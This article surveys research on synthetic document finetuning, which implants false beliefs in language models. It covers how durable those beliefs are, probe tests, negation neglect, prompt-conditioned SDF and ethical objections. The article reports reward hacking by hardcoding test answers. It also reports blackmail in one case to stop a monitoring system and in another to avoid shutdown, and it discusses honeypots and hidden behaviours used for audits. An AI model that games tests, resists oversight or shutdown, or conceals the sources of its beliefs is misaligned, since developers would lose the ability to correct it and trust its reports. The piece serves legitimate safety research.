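Prompted models often gave up the claim when the researchers challenged them, while SDF models mostly kept to it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation, and SDF models sometimes tried to convince Claude, using details from the invented world.

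Beliefs in egregious claims were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. Its answers depended on the task, so neither one alone shows what it believes.

Longer reasoning did not weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used SDF on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and had it generate up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. For any given fact, it switched between the implanted belief and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about baking cakes, it mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F. By contrast, the edited reasoning model that Ren and colleagues tested abandoned several AlphaEdit edits while reasoning, probably because SDF also supplies supporting details, which leave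 fewer contradictions to find. But current models may also just be poor at checking what they have learned, and better training in reasoning could change the result.

### Whether the activations represent it as true

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most claims, except the most egregious, passed after either SDF or prompting. Prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, so a model can evidently pass this test without a stable belief.

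In a stricter test, the researchers included implanted claims in the probe's training examples. They used 60 facts: 20 false and 20 true ones implanted in one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B), and 20 that were not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe missed all the false events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before, but it detected most of the less plausible claims.

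Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The probe partly relied on features that respond to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to recognize that style.

SDF worked better when the unedited model assigned a higher probability to the false answer. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most tests. SDF instilled the claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights.

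### Documents that deny their own claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning label stops a model from learning a false claim. They put a sentence at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a second version, they also listed the false parts. The labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did not help either.

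When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model used the labels to identify them as false. But training rewards a model for predicting every sentence, and nearly all the sentences after the label asserted the claim. This effect is now called negation neglect, after the title of a 2026 paper.

A warning did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt described the false world and told the model to pretend it was real. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not fully prevent it.

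In these experiments, the denial appeared in one place and the claim everywhere else, so the results do not show what a model learns from an article that refutes a claim sentence by sentence.

### Effects on other knowledge

A model trained on one subject tends to bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done well in its trials. Models trained this way without the marker and the ordinary web pages sometimes mentioned the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions. Both additions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, because the documents had described it as surprising.

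The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests whether such training does wider damage. It applies a probe to a model's activations to score how true 40 simple statements appear, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for Llama 3 (8B) after training on different texts.

| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
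| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A false new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking travel | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on false documents about each of the three subjects made truth and falsehood harder to separate, even with a new probe trained afterward. The post attributes this to the falsehoods. However, correct mathematics problems reduced the gap between truth and falsehood more than the baking documents did, so unfamiliar text alone may cause some of the change. The two largest drops also came from the larger sets of false documents. A better control would be synthetic documents written in the same way about true claims.

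In this model, the probe's score for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while its average score for related statements fell from 0.47 to 0.45. In a smaller model with 3 billion weights, the score for related statements rose by 0.27, but scores for some unrelated statements also rose. These results are tentative because each set had only 20 statements, but they suggest that good answers from a 70-billion-weight model do not guarantee that belief will spread the same way in a small one.

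### A belief that did not guide later learning

SDF could be more useful if an implanted belief affected what a model learned in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) tested whether it does, using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also become harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A known remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this case.

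Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 (70B) the same message beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. The model then approved of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates, so it held the belief by the usual tests, which look at a model's answers.

They next trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Afterwards they scored it on ten measures of misalignment, where a higher score is worse. One measure was whether it would blackmail somebody to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

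SDF made the outcome worse. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs without SDF, and between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs with it. Inoculation prompts during training, by contrast, kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that pretraining presumably created.

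That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the age of the association. The documents about acceptable cheating also discussed AI safety at length, and the researchers suspect that this strengthened the link they wanted to break. The model was already more misaligned on the monitoring test before any reinforcement learning. The researchers used only one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. Still, the result shows a gap in the tests of belief depth, which measure how a model answers now but not how the belief affects later training.

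### Putting the claim in the prompt

SDF requires a separate round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a labelled field of its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. The training examples put a false fact in that field, followed by a document that treats the fact as true, and the model learns to predict only the document. They trained the main version of Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts. The training data also included some true facts, and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant field, so that the model would behave normally when the field didn't matter.

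An answer counted as belief only if it agreed with the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of answers that counted as belief was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the share rose by an average of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts.

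Those test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was lower. It rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the claims about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. It was mostly obeying the field, so the method may not carry over easily to more capable models.

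Prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers asked the model to classify 24 real names, such as the Irrawaddy River, and 24 invented ones, such as the Ondari River, as real or fictional. Separation is the average probability the model gave to "real" for the real names minus the average for the invented ones.

| Model | Real names judged real | Invented names judged real | Separation |
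|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

Both methods made the model more likely to accept invented things as real, but not more likely to reject real ones. Prompt-conditioned SDF may have done less harm partly because its training data included answers from the original model.

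Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They converted its activations into words and counted how many of the top ten were terms such as "false" and "incorrect". Just after reading a false fact in the field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. After training, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. But the trained model's activations also yielded far fewer of these words for false statements outside the field, so the training may have suppressed signs of falsehood more generally.

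To stop the model from citing its prompt, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the claim without mentioning the source. This raised the belief rate, and the model matched ordinary SDF on some tests. The researchers warn that the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model could have learned to hide its source without believing the claim any more than before. When users contradicted it twice, the model still held to the claim in 55% of conversations, up from 47% before the reinforcement learning.

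### What researchers use it for

Most uses of SDF are in safety research. Besides the applications in the first section, researchers use it to build models with hidden beliefs or behaviours, then check whether auditors can find them. They also use implanted beliefs to set up honeypots, which are situations designed to expose a misaligned model.

These tests are informative only if the researchers know what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model's beliefs and motives are still difficult to establish after it is fine-tuned for such a test. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, so an auditor could mistake a successfully implanted belief for deception.

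Changing beliefs through the prompt has not yet helped with audits. Sutradhar and Roger gave the trained 27-billion-weight model a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 trials with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when they wrote in the field that the situation was real. The difference is too small to show an effect.

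Synthetic documents can also teach a model the principles its developers want it to follow, and these documents don't have to contain falsehoods. Anthropic describes a method called model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about such principles before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on documents with different principles adopted different values, even though their later training was identical. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions by AI agents. According to Jose and Stastny, an OpenAI study found that the effects of similar training often disappeared after further training and in more realistic tests. Developers may therefore need to reinforce the principles at later stages.

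### The objection that SDF deceives the model

Critics of SDF object that it involves lying to the model. Pretraining text and users' messages inevitably contain some lies, but fine-tuning is where developers deliberately tell a model what to do. The critics fear that falsehoods there could distress models or teach them to distrust everything their developers say. Lying also creates a practical problem if developers ever need a model to believe a promise, for example that it won't be harmed if it admits to having bad goals.

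One reply is to restrict the technique to research. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, regard their version as a research tool, not something for deployed models. This limits how many copies of a model hold false beliefs, but it does not fully resolve the worry about trust. Safety tests are most useful when they resemble real use, so a deployed model may be unable to tell whether it is a research copy that somebody has misled.

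Another reply is that developers could disclose the practice without revealing the particular falsehoods. They could tell a model that some of what it learned about virology is deliberately wrong, as a teacher might warn a class that the course contains deliberate errors in dangerous details. To critics, such a warning also confirms that the developers are willing to falsify its training material.

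The critics also expect implanted beliefs to be brittle, because a capable model may notice that the documents are artificial. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of SDF before implanting false facts, it believed those facts just as firmly. Jose and Stastny's results give the critics more support, because the model defended the implanted belief in debate but still became misaligned in later training.
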